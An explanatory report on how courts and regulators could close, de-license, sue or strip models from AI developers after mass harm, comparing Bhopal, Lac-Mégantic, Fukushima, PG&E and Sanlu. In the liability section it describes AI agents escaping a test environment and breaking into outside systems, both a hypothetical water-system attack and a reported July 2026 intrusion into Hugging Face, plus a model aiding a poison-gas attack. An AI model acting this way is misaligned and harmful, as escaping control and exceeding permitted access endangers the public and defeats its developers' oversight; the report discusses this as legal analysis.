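# Closing, de-licensing and suing companies that cause mass harm: the case of AI developers

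## What can be ended when a company causes a disaster?

A company that causes mass harm can face lawsuits, criminal charges, loss of its permission to operate, bankruptcy and, rarely, the end of its legal existence. Mass harm here means an event that kills or seriously injures many people or does about a billion dollars or more in damage. Courts and regulators have long used these measures against chemical plants, drug makers and banks. Legislators and litigants are now working out how the measures apply to frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

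A demand to "shut down" such a company can mean dissolving it as a legal entity, revoking its permission to carry on an activity, withdrawing the product that did the damage, or ending its present owners' control. Each requires a different procedure and leaves different things in place.

### The company as a legal person

In law, a company is a person. It can own buildings, sign contracts, borrow money and appear in court under its own name, and it continues to exist when its founders die or sell their shares. The state gives it this status by granting a charter. In the United States, the founders get one by filing a short document with a state government, very often Delaware's.

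Because a company is a separate legal person, its debts are its own. Under the rule of limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for shares in a developer, which then loses a $40 billion lawsuit but has only $15 billion. The shares become worthless, but the victims cannot collect anything from the investor, and $25 billion goes unpaid unless there is insurance. The rule protects people only as shareholders, so victims may still sue a director or manager for that person's own wrongs. The families who sued OpenAI over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

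A large business is often a group of legal persons, made up of a parent company and its subsidiaries, so ending one does not necessarily end the others. California legislators took account of such groups in SB 53, the state's frontier AI law of September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control.

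### Civil, criminal and administrative proceedings

In a civil case, a private person, a company or a government sues for money or a court order. The claimant usually only has to show that its version of events is more likely than not to be true. The Tumbler Ridge suits are civil, and so are the complaints against OpenAI that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026, described in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

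Normally only a public prosecutor brings a criminal case, and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and, for most serious offences, a guilty state of mind. Courts can convict a company as well as its managers, but they cannot imprison a company, so its usual penalties are fines, probation and orders to compensate victims. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that on 30 September 2026 a bipartisan group of US senators pressed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI models when someone misuses the models. The proposal changed no law.

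Administrative proceedings start with an agency that acts under powers a legislature has given it. Depending on the statute, the agency can inspect premises, demand documents, impose fines or withdraw a permit, sometimes before any judge has looked at the matter, and the company can then usually appeal to a court. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating AI companies' potential liability for harm to consumers by the end of September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*

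Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, mixes these routes. An emergency management agency administers it, but the attorney general enforces its civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the statute gives private persons no right to sue. A victim in Illinois would have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence or defective products.

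### Four endings

An invented developer, Larkfield AI, illustrates the differences. An agent (a program that acts on its own over many steps) running on Larkfield's model, Lark-3, breaks into a regional water system. The attack kills 140 people and does $2 billion of damage. In Larkfield's country, frontier developers need a licence, which is official permission to carry on a regulated activity and is separate from the charter.

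**The legal person.** Suppose Larkfield's insurers pay every victim in full and a court still dissolves the company. Because no debts remain, everything Larkfield owned passes to its only shareholder, a parent company that already holds its own licence. The parent runs Lark-3 on the same servers, for the same customers and with the same investors. The dissolution has removed Larkfield from the state's register but changed very little else.

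This time the regulator suspends Larkfield's licence, which is its **permission to act**. The company still exists and has the same shareholders. It still owns Lark-3 and owes its staff their salaries, but it may not offer the model to anyone. If the suspension ends after six months, Larkfield can switch Lark-3 back on the same day.

Where an activity needs no licence, a court order to stop it can have much the same effect as revoking one. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a state court to bar OpenAI temporarily from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group, as The Indian Express reported. In November, a coalition of advocacy groups asked a judge in San Francisco to stop five developers from building or deploying certain new models, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*. Both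 requests concern the companies' future activities, and neither order would by itself take away a charter or delete a model already in use.

**The product.** The nearest equivalents to recalling a faulty car are withdrawing an AI model from service and destroying it. If a court orders Larkfield to delete Lark-3, the company keeps its charter, licence and shareholders, and its engineers can begin training Lark-4 from the same code and data unless the order covers those too. Lawyers call this a model deletion order, or algorithmic disgorgement, and the usual ground is that the developer obtained the training data unlawfully. At least one plaintiff has asked for it on other grounds. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, and his suit against OpenAI seeks algorithmic disgorgement as well as damages, according to a news report, Elbadil's *رجل يقاضي OpenAI ويتهم ChatGPT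 بمساعدة زوجته على تدبير تسميمه*. Prosecutors dropped the charges against his wife for lack of evidence (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*).

**Ownership** ends when Larkfield's shareholders sell their shares or the state seizes them. The new owners appoint new directors, but Larkfield remains the same legal person, with the same licence and model, and still owes the victims whatever it owed before. If Larkfield sells its assets instead, the buyer takes the model and the contracts, and Larkfield remains as a shell holding the purchase price and the debts.

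In practice, one ending often leads to others. A company barred from selling its only product soon runs short of money, and a dissolved company with no parent company to take over its assets has to sell them. But dissolving a developer may only transfer its model to a new owner, so a judge who wants a dangerous model out of use has to order that specifically.

### Dissolution, winding up, insolvency and Chapter 11

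A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than it owns. An insolvent company can keep operating for months, which is easy to miss because people often use "bankrupt", "liquidated" and "dissolved" almost interchangeably.

Winding up, also called liquidation, means collecting and selling the company's assets and paying its creditors before it ceases to exist. A healthy company can go through it if the owners want their money back. Dissolution is the legal end of the company's existence, whether or not it can pay its debts. The order varies. In Delaware, for example, a company dissolves first and then survives for a limited period to wind up.

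Chapter 11 is the US bankruptcy procedure in which a company keeps operating while it reorganises or sells its business under court supervision. If Larkfield entered Chapter 11 after the attack, its customers might not notice any interruption in Lark-3.

### What an AI developer consists of

How much any of these measures achieves depends on what the company consists of. Much of an AI developer can move elsewhere if the company fails, whereas a chemical plant stays where it is.

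| Part | Copying | Leaving | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Easy and exact | By theft, licensing or publication | Only of copies whose location is known |
| Code | Easy and exact | By the same routes | Only of copies whose location is known |
| Training data | Possible, though bulky | By the same routes, unless a supplier's terms forbid it | Possible, subject to other people's rights in the data |
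| Staff | Impossible | By resignation | Impossible |
| Computing contracts | Impossible | The provider may cancel | A buyer can sometimes take the contract over; chips the developer owns are ordinary property |
| Customers | A customer list copies easily | Whenever their contracts allow | Unpaid bills and contracts, but not loyalty |

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. An official can seize a disk containing the weights and order the company to delete its other copies, but has no sure way to find out whether another copy exists elsewhere. Some developers publish their weights, and the copies that other people have downloaded can't be recalled.

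Legislators already treat the escape of weights as a separate danger. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their removal, is a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer must report it to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The Illinois law sets a 72-hour deadline. Large developers must also publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, including by insiders.

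A closed developer's staff could also take their skills to a competitor. An employer can protect its documents and trade secrets, but proving that a rival has taken them is hard. The developer xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining secrets through former xAI employees. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in June 2026 without leave to amend, finding that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information, as Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported. Engineers from a closed developer who left its files behind would face even less legal risk.

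Computing power is harder to take away unnoticed. Training a frontier model requires an enormous amount of it (the California and Illinois laws start at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros), so a developer needs its own data centres or long contracts with someone who has them. Running a finished model takes far less. Cutting off a developer's computing supply may therefore stop its next model but do little to prevent someone from running a stolen copy of the last one.

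### How large is mass harm?

American legislators have begun to set numerical thresholds for AI disasters. California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. The threshold for deaths and injuries is therefore 51 people, though summaries often give it as 50. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill gives the same definition. New York's law and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use virtually the same test.

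A second Illinois bill, SB 3444, has a higher casualty threshold than California's. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. An attack with 70 casualties and modest damage would meet California's threshold but not this one. SB 3444 is not law. The Illinois General Assembly's record of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), shows no vote, and the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026.

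The thresholds also have different legal effects. California's defines which risks large developers must assess in advance and which outcomes they must report, but crossing it does not make anyone liable. Under SB 3444, a developer would escape liability for harm that reached the threshold if it had published certain safety documents and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Neither text provides for a company to lose its charter or licence once deaths reach a set number.

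For SB 53 to apply, the harm must be large and the model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. SB 3444 has a similar list but doesn't treat loss of control as a separate item. Both lists would cover Larkfield's water attack, but probably not a massacre that a gunman planned with a chatbot's help, however many people he shot.

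As of 4 December 2026, no court appears to have held an AI developer responsible for harm on this scale, and courts have hardly faced the question. "We haven't seen the firm-busting case yet," Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told The Indian Express, though he could imagine one. The deadliest event in the pending cases is the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which the attacker killed eight people and injured around two dozen, well short of either threshold. The 2025 shooting at Florida State University killed two people. On 25 November, OpenAI was still asking a federal court to dismiss the resulting suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

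OpenAI has asked for the dismissal of 41 suits in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ruled on 3 December that most of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT must enter the public record, as Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reported. Her order does not decide whether OpenAI is liable. On 17 December she is due to hear the company's request to move the cases to British Columbia.

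## What happened to companies responsible for earlier disasters?

The five companies below caused mass harm in older industries. They made pesticide, carried oil by rail, generated nuclear power, ran electricity lines and sold infant milk. Two of them stopped trading, but no judge dissolved either one as a punishment.

### Union Carbide

On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, in central India. The factory belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, in which Union Carbide Corporation of New York held 50.9% of the shares. The Indian government later counted 5,295 deaths and more than 527,000 minor injuries, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023). Campaigners estimate several times as many deaths.

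No civil court ever ruled on whether the American company Union Carbide was liable for the Bhopal disaster. In 1985 India's parliament gave the government the exclusive right to pursue claims on the victims' behalf. A federal judge in New York dismissed the American lawsuits the next year, largely because the witnesses and evidence were in India. The government then sued in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. In February 1989, before any trial, Union Carbide agreed to pay $470 million, about a seventh of that amount. The judges who approved the settlement had assumed about 3,000 deaths.

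They accepted so much less partly because a larger sum might have been hard to collect. The Indian subsidiary's assets came to around one billion rupees, while the settlement was worth about 7.5 billion. To collect more than the subsidiary owned, the government would have had to enforce an Indian judgment in the United States. The judges feared that American courts would refuse, because Indian law held companies to a stricter standard of liability than American law did.

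Union Carbide paid on time. Interest and a rising dollar then enlarged the fund, and victims eventually received more than 30 billion rupees, though about half of that came in a second round that the Supreme Court of India ordered only in 2004. In 2010 the government asked the court to make Union Carbide pay more, and it lost in 2023. The judges pointed out that a 1991 ruling had made India responsible for any shortfall and had required the government to insure about 100,000 residents against later illness. The government never bought the insurance, a failure the judges called "gross negligence".

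The 1989 settlement also ended the criminal cases, including a charge of culpable homicide against Union Carbide's former chairman, Warren Anderson. In 1991 the court upheld the payment but revived the criminal cases, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Court Affirms Bhopal Deal but Lifts U.S. Firm's Immunity*. Anderson stayed in the United States and died in 2014 without standing trial. In June 2010, more than 25 years after the leak, a court in Bhopal sentenced seven executives of the Indian subsidiary to two years each, The Free Press Journal reported.

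The factory never reopened, but Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary both carried on. Union Carbide sold its shares in the subsidiary in 1994, and the new owner renamed it Eveready Industries India, which still makes batteries, though Union Carbide's lawyers told the Supreme Court that the subsidiary had been wound up. Union Carbide has belonged to Dow, a larger American chemical maker, since 2001. In its own account, *Government of India Curative Petition*, Dow says it maintained that the Indian court had no jurisdiction over it in the 2010 case because it does no business directly in India.

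### The Montreal, Maine and Atlantic Railway

Late on 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set seven hand brakes, which supplied about a third of the force needed to hold the train, and relied on the air brakes for the rest. A locomotive then caught fire. Firefighters shut down its engine, which had been maintaining the pressure in the air brakes, and the train began to roll at about 1 a.m. It derailed in the town at 65 miles an hour and exploded, killing 47 people.

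These facts come from the Quebec Court of Appeal's *Procureur général du Québec c. Compagnie de chemin de fer Canadien Pacifique* (2025), which upheld a trial judge's finding that the engineer and the railway were at fault. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found in its *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* that the company had never audited its own safety system or assessed the risk of leaving trains on that slope. The Board also found that, since 2005, government inspectors had noted problems with how the company secured trains but had not made sure that it corrected them.

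The railway's liability insurance paid C$25 million, about 3% of the maximum value given to the derailment claims for a creditors' vote in 2015. That maximum was about C$844 million, based on the category limits in the *Nineteenth Report of the Monitor on the Petitioner's Plan of Arrangement* (2015) by Richter, the firm a Quebec court had appointed to monitor the insolvency. The limits determined voting weight and were not a court's measure of the damage.

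Selling the railway could not cover the shortfall. A subsidiary of Fortress Investment Group, a New York investment firm, bid $14.25 million for it, and some locomotives excluded from the deal brought the total value to $15.85 million. Some estimates of the clean-up alone were $200 million or more, according to the Associated Press' *Judges OK sale of railroad in Canada disaster*.

The railway's Canadian company and its American parent both filed for protection from creditors a month after the derailment. According to Richter, everyone involved understood from the start that real compensation would have to come from others who might be liable. Irving Oil (which had bought the crude), oil producers, tank-car lessors, insurers, the Canadian government and the railway's own directors all contributed in return for releases from every lawsuit over the derailment. Richter (2015) announced that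 the fund reached C$460 million in December 2015. About C$114 million of it went to a trust for the families of the dead, an average of roughly C$2.4 million for each person killed.

Canadian Pacific, the larger railway that had handed the train to the Montreal, Maine and Atlantic, refused to pay anything. It denied all responsibility, as Global News' *Lac-Mégantic* reported, and won at trial and on appeal. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the victims' case, according to paNOW's *Lac-Mégantic* (2026).

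A railway in Canada also needs a certificate of fitness from the Canadian Transportation Agency, which checks that it has enough liability insurance. The agency wrote to the railway four days after the derailment. On 13 August it suspended the certificate, effective 20 August, on purely financial grounds. According to the agency's *Order No. 2013-R-266* (2013), the accident had used up half the policy's total limit, and the railway's parent could not afford even the first part of a claim, which the railway had to pay itself. That part was $250,000 in the policy the railway held the following spring.

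The suspension did not take effect that month because, within days, the agency accepted new evidence of insurance and let the trains run until 1 October, according to Claims Journal's *Canada Allows Railway Behind Disaster to Operate* (2013). More postponements followed. By March 2014 the railway was asking for time so that its customers would have a service until the sale closed, and the agency agreed, noting that the company would carry no crude oil in the meantime (Canadian Transportation Agency, *Decision No. 113-R-2014*). The railway therefore kept operating until 30 June 2014, almost a year after its train destroyed the town centre.

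The Fortress subsidiary, renamed the Central Maine and Quebec Railway, had received its own certificate a few days earlier (Progressive Railroading, *Central Maine & Quebec Railway to begin operating in Canada*, 2014). At the end of 2019 Canadian Pacific bought the new company's Canadian arm, so the line through Lac-Mégantic now belongs to the railway that had refused to contribute. Canadian Pacific has to carry at least C$1 billion of cover for each accident (Canadian Transportation Agency, *Determination No. R-2021-36*, 2021), which is forty times the old railway's limit.

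Nobody was convicted of causing the deaths at Lac-Mégantic. A jury acquitted three employees of criminal charges in January 2018, and two of them were among the six people who pleaded guilty to lesser offences the next month, as Railway Age's *MMA, employees fined in Lac-Mégantic case* reported. The engineer received a six-month sentence to serve in the community, and the other five, including the company's president, paid fines of C$50,000 each. The railway was fined C$1 million for polluting water where fish live. These were the maximum penalties for the offences, according to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Finding of Guilt and Guilty Pleas in Lac-Mégantic Cases* (2018). The railway's Canadian company, which had no tracks or trains left, was still a defendant in the 2025 appeal.

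### TEPCO

The Tokyo Electric Power Company, or TEPCO, ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the plant's cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes.

The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, that of a worker who developed lung cancer. Fukushima prefecture has recorded more than 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths, many among elderly people during or after evacuation, but this total includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami as well as by the reactor accident. An inquiry commissioned by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made, because TEPCO and its regulators had known of the tsunami risk and failed to act.

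Victims of the Fukushima accident did not have to prove carelessness, because a 1961 Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable without fault and without any upper limit. TEPCO had to arrange cover of only ¥120 billion per site. By 2025 it had paid more than ¥11 trillion in compensation, over ninety times as much, and the state supplied the money because TEPCO did not have it.

When the cabinet set out its support scheme in May 2011, it said it was keeping TEPCO in business so that the company could pay victims promptly, stabilise the wrecked plant and maintain the electricity supply. Tokyo and its surroundings depended on TEPCO's power stations and grid, and its engineers knew the damaged reactors best. Bankruptcy would also have threatened compensation, because Japanese electricity law gave TEPCO's bondholders priority over ordinary creditors, including the evacuees. The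 bondholders could have taken much of what the company still owned.

A new public fund began advancing the compensation money, which TEPCO and the other nuclear operators repay through yearly contributions. In July 2012 the fund also bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares, which gave it just over half of the votes. The state thus gained control of the company, but TEPCO remained the same legal entity and still owed its debts. Critics objected that the rescue protected banks and bondholders, who would have shared the losses in a bankruptcy, at the expense of electricity customers and taxpayers.

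TEPCO never lost its general permission to supply electricity, though it gave up all the reactors at Fukushima. The nuclear regulator barred it from operating another plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, from April 2021 to December 2023, but this was because of later security lapses there.

Public prosecutors declined to charge TEPCO's managers. A citizens' panel overrode them, as Japanese law allows, and three former executives went on trial for professional negligence over the deaths of 44 people, mostly hospital patients who had to evacuate. A Tokyo court acquitted them in 2019. An appeal court agreed, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two who were still alive. Shareholders also sued, and in 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about ¥13 trillion, but the Tokyo High Court reversed the order in June 2025.

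### Pacific Gas and Electric

On 8 November 2018 a worn hook on an old transmission tower in northern California broke and dropped a live wire. The resulting Camp Fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. The line belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a private company that supplies power or gas to about 16 million people.

In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. Its chief executive answered "guilty" to each death as the judge read out the names. The company paid a fine of about $3.5 million, the most the law allowed, and another $500,000 towards the investigation. Prosecutors did not charge any individuals.

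PG&E was still on probation for earlier crimes when Paradise burned. One of its gas pipelines had exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, in 2010, killing eight people. In 2016, a federal jury convicted the company of breaking pipeline safety rules and obstructing the investigation.

The civil claims were a far greater threat to PG&E. California courts make a utility pay for property that its equipment burns, even if the utility was not careless, and PG&E expected to owe more than $30 billion for the fires of 2017 and 2018. It was in Chapter 11 bankruptcy from January 2019 to July 2020 and kept supplying power throughout.

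Under PG&E's reorganisation plan, a trust for fire victims was to receive $13.5 billion, half in cash and half in PG&E shares. The trust came to own about 22% of the company, so people who had lost homes or relatives had a financial interest in the success of the firm responsible. They also bore the risk of a low share price, and the shares were worth well under the planned $6.75 billion on the day the trust received them. The trust later sold the shares, and by 2024 it was paying about 70% of each approved claim.

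PG&E's chief executive at the time of the fire left in January 2019, and the company replaced most of its board. In 2022, former directors and officers settled a claim by the victims' trust for $117 million, which their insurers paid.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company, also attached a condition when it approved the plan in May 2020. It set up a ladder of six steps for use if PG&E's safety record did not improve:

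1. extra reporting and a plan to correct the failure;
2. closer oversight of the company's management;
3. an independent monitor;
4. a chief restructuring officer;
5. a receiver, who would run the company in place of its managers;
6. a review of its licence to operate, which could end in revocation.

Legislators prepared for the last step, revocation, with a state law in June 2020. It provided for a non-profit company, Golden State Energy, that could take over PG&E's system and keep the power on. The commission put PG&E on the first step in April 2021, after the company had failed to prioritize clearing trees around its most dangerous lines, and removed it in December 2022. PG&E has never been put on a higher step.

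### Sanlu

In September 2008 China's health authorities traced an outbreak of kidney stones among babies to milk powder containing melamine, an industrial chemical. Dealers had been adding it to watered-down milk because it makes the protein content look higher in standard tests. At least six babies died and about 300,000 fell ill. Inspectors found melamine in the products of 22 companies. The Sanlu Group, one of the country's largest makers of infant formula, had the highest concentrations.

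The authorities halted Sanlu's production that month. In January 2009 a court in Sanlu's home city, Shijiazhuang, found that the company's managers had learned of the contamination by early August 2008 and kept selling the milk. The court fined the company almost 50 million yuan (about $7 million) and sentenced its chairwoman, Tian Wenhua, to life in prison. Three other executives received between five and fifteen years. China executed two men who had made or sold the adulterated ingredients.

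The dairy companies jointly funded a compensation scheme that paid 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) for a death, 30,000 for a serious illness and 2,000 for a mild one. Sanlu, already insolvent, had to borrow its share, and the court declared it bankrupt in February 2009. Three weeks later Sanyuan, a rival from Beijing, bought its main assets at auction for 616.5 million yuan, and then made dairy products in Sanlu's factories. When the bankruptcy closed that November, nothing was left for unsecured creditors, so a family that had refused the scheme could no longer collect anything from Sanlu. Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy company and large shareholder in Sanlu, lost its investment but, because of limited liability, did not have to cover Sanlu's remaining debts.

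### The outcomes compared

| | Union Carbide | Montreal, Maine and Atlantic | TEPCO | PG&E | Sanlu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deaths** | 5,295 by the government's 2010 count | 47 | One attributed to radiation; many more after evacuation | 85 | At least 6 |
| **Legal findings** | No civil ruling on the parent's liability; convictions in India | At fault in civil court; guilty of a pollution offence | Liable without fault | Guilty of 84 counts of manslaughter | Guilty of selling substandard products |
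| **Victims received** | $470 million, plus growth of the fund | C$460 million fund, mostly from others | More than ¥11 trillion, advanced by the state | Trust with a planned value of $13.5 billion | Fixed sums from an industry scheme |
| **Company** | Survives as part of Dow | Stopped trading in 2014 | Survives under state control | Survives | Bankrupt in 2009 |
| **Permission to operate** | Bhopal plant never reopened | Suspension postponed until the sale | Kept, apart from a ban at one plant | Kept; first of six steps used | Production halted |
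| **Assets** | Indian subsidiary sold | Sold to a Fortress subsidiary | Kept | Kept | Sold to Sanyuan |
| **Managers** | Chairman never tried; seven Indian executives sentenced | Fines; one sentence served in the community | Acquitted | None charged | Chairwoman jailed for life |

The number of deaths does not explain which companies went out of business. The Bhopal leak killed more than a hundred times as many people as the derailment, by the government's count, yet Union Carbide survived while the railway closed. The two firms that went out of business were the ones that could not pay and were not rescued.

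TEPCO could not pay either, and PG&E sought protection from its creditors with more than $30 billion of expected claims. Both survived because millions of people needed electricity the next day and no other company could supply it. The railway's customers also needed a service, but another operator could run the same trains on the same track, so the regulator only had to keep the old company going until a buyer was ready. Sanlu was even easier to replace because competitors already sold the same product. Few people depended on Union Carbide's Bhopal factory, which closed for good, and the parent company could afford the settlement, which the Indian courts had kept small enough to collect.

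In all five cases, much of the business continued under the same company or a buyer. Production ended for good at the Bhopal factory and the Fukushima Daiichi plant, but Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary kept making batteries and TEPCO kept supplying electricity. No regulator permanently revoked a company's general permission to operate.

These five cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show what deters other companies. They leave out firms that took more care and had no disaster, and nobody can observe what the same managers would have done under a harsher law. PG&E's conviction over San Bruno did not prevent the Camp Fire. In September 2020, three months after the company pleaded guilty to manslaughter, a tree hit one of its lines and started another fire, which killed four people. That casts doubt on fines of a few million dollars for a company of PG&E's size, but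 it is no evidence on whether closure would have worked better. China punished Sanlu and its managers far more severely, yet inspectors there still found milk powder laced with melamine in 2010, some of it apparently left over from 2008. To test deterrence, researchers would need accident records from many comparable firms, including those that never made the news, before and after a change in penalties.

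## When is an AI developer legally responsible for mass harm?

People who fled Fukushima could claim compensation from TEPCO, the plant's operator, without proving negligence, because Japan had removed that requirement for nuclear accidents fifty years earlier. Neither the United States nor Britain has done the same for frontier AI. Victims of an AI disaster would have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products, or persuade a court to hold the developer liable without proof of negligence, as it could a company that stores explosives.

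Their chances depend heavily on how the harm came about. Two invented cases, both involving Larkfield AI, show why.

In the **station attack**, a man with no training in chemistry spends several weeks asking Lark-3 how to make a poisonous gas and when a city's main railway station is busiest. The model answers. He releases the gas at the station and kills 120 people.

The **water attack** is the one already described, but it begins differently. Larkfield was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model on a closed network, with some safeguards switched off. The agent found a way out and broke into the water system, though no one had instructed it to.

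### Negligence

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused harm of a kind it could have foreseen. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that developers already owe this duty under American law to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. The people in the station need not have been Larkfield's customers to be owed this duty.

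A jury would decide whether Larkfield had taken reasonable care. It would consider whether the company had tested whether Lark-3 would help with chemical weapons, whether it used the same filters as its competitors, and what its staff did if the man's account raised an alarm. Breaking a safety statute or ignoring common industry practice is strong evidence of carelessness, and obeying the regulations is usually not a complete defence. But norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* observed, so the jury would have few established standards for judging Larkfield's conduct.

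The station claim is most likely to fail on causation. The victims must show that the deaths would probably not have happened if Larkfield had taken proper care. If the man could have found the same instructions in a library or through a competitor's model, a better filter on Lark-3 might not have prevented the deaths. The claim is much stronger if the model corrected mistakes that would otherwise have stopped him.

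Larkfield would also argue that the killer's crime was an "intervening cause" that broke the causal link between the company's carelessness and the deaths. American courts increasingly excuse the defendant only if the crime was unforeseeable. But AI companies have warned for years that people might misuse their models to make weapons, and California requires large developers to publish how they assess that risk, so Larkfield would struggle to argue that the crime was unforeseeable.

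Courts can still rule for the developer on policy grounds. Some have protected gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability undesirable or hard to administer. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore expect states to differ on whether developers are liable for AI misuse.

No human criminal carried out the water attack, and an AI agent is not a legal person, so Larkfield could hardly blame the agent as an independent wrongdoer. The company would also struggle to call the escape unforeseeable, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents had already got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed.

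The victims would still need evidence that the attack came from Larkfield's agent, and the best records would be on Larkfield's computers. Larkfield might also blame the water utility for poor security. In most American states, that defense would divide the damages between Larkfield and the utility or reduce what the utility itself could recover, but the families would keep their claim.

English judges would probably be more cautious about the station attack. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal expert group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a non-binding statement on unintended harm from AI. According to a summary on Mondaq, the taskforce thinks existing law is flexible enough to deal with AI, but that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty over uses it could not foresee.

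The taskforce recognises a possible exception for a developer that creates a "source of danger" by building a model without suitable safeguards while knowing what harm its misuse could do. It calls liability in such cases "not impossible" but expects them to be rare, and the more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the facts would have to be. These doubts apply less to the water attack, because Larkfield chose how the model was used.

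### Defective products

In a product liability case, the court examines the product rather than the company's conduct. A product can be defective because of its design or because it lacks an adequate warning. In many American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, so the parties repeat much of the argument about whether the company took reasonable care. In other states, the test is whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

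Claimants first have to establish that an AI model is a product. When van der Merwe and colleagues surveyed the limited case law in 2024, courts usually seemed not to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object such as a car.

A case about one death has since made that answer less certain. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and its parent company, Alphabet. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. At that stage she had to assume Garcia's factual allegations were true.

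Conway treated the app as a product for claims that arose from its design, not from ideas or expressions in the conversations. Garcia had complained, for instance, that the app did not check users' ages and that its characters imitated human hesitation. Conway relied partly on a Florida trial court's 2022 ruling that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product. The claimant in that case said they were hit by a driver whom the app had distracted.

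The judge also found that Character Technologies could owe a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company was in a position to control. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

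Google also remained a defendant. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and supplied essential computing power. If so, it could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. Victims of a small developer might use the same argument to seek damages from a richer supplier.

The main dispute over the station attack would be whether the victims' claims concern the product's design or its expression. American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. In 2002 a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims that video games, films and internet material had led a teenager to shoot his classmates. Larkfield would argue that the victims' claims were really about information. The victims would reply that a missing filter is a design fault, and could cite Conway's reasoning that the harmful conversations were "only possible because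 of the alleged design defects".

Product liability law is a poor fit for the water attack, even though nobody's speech is at issue. Strict product liability applies to companies that sell or otherwise supply a product, and Larkfield had not supplied the unreleased model to anyone.

*Garcia* is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before any jury or appeal court considered the case. But Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes it as part of a wider shift, because courts had already begun to examine the design of social media platforms in the same way. Goldman thought, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that early victories like this might give claimants "false hope", but that lawsuits might also overwhelm the AI industry.

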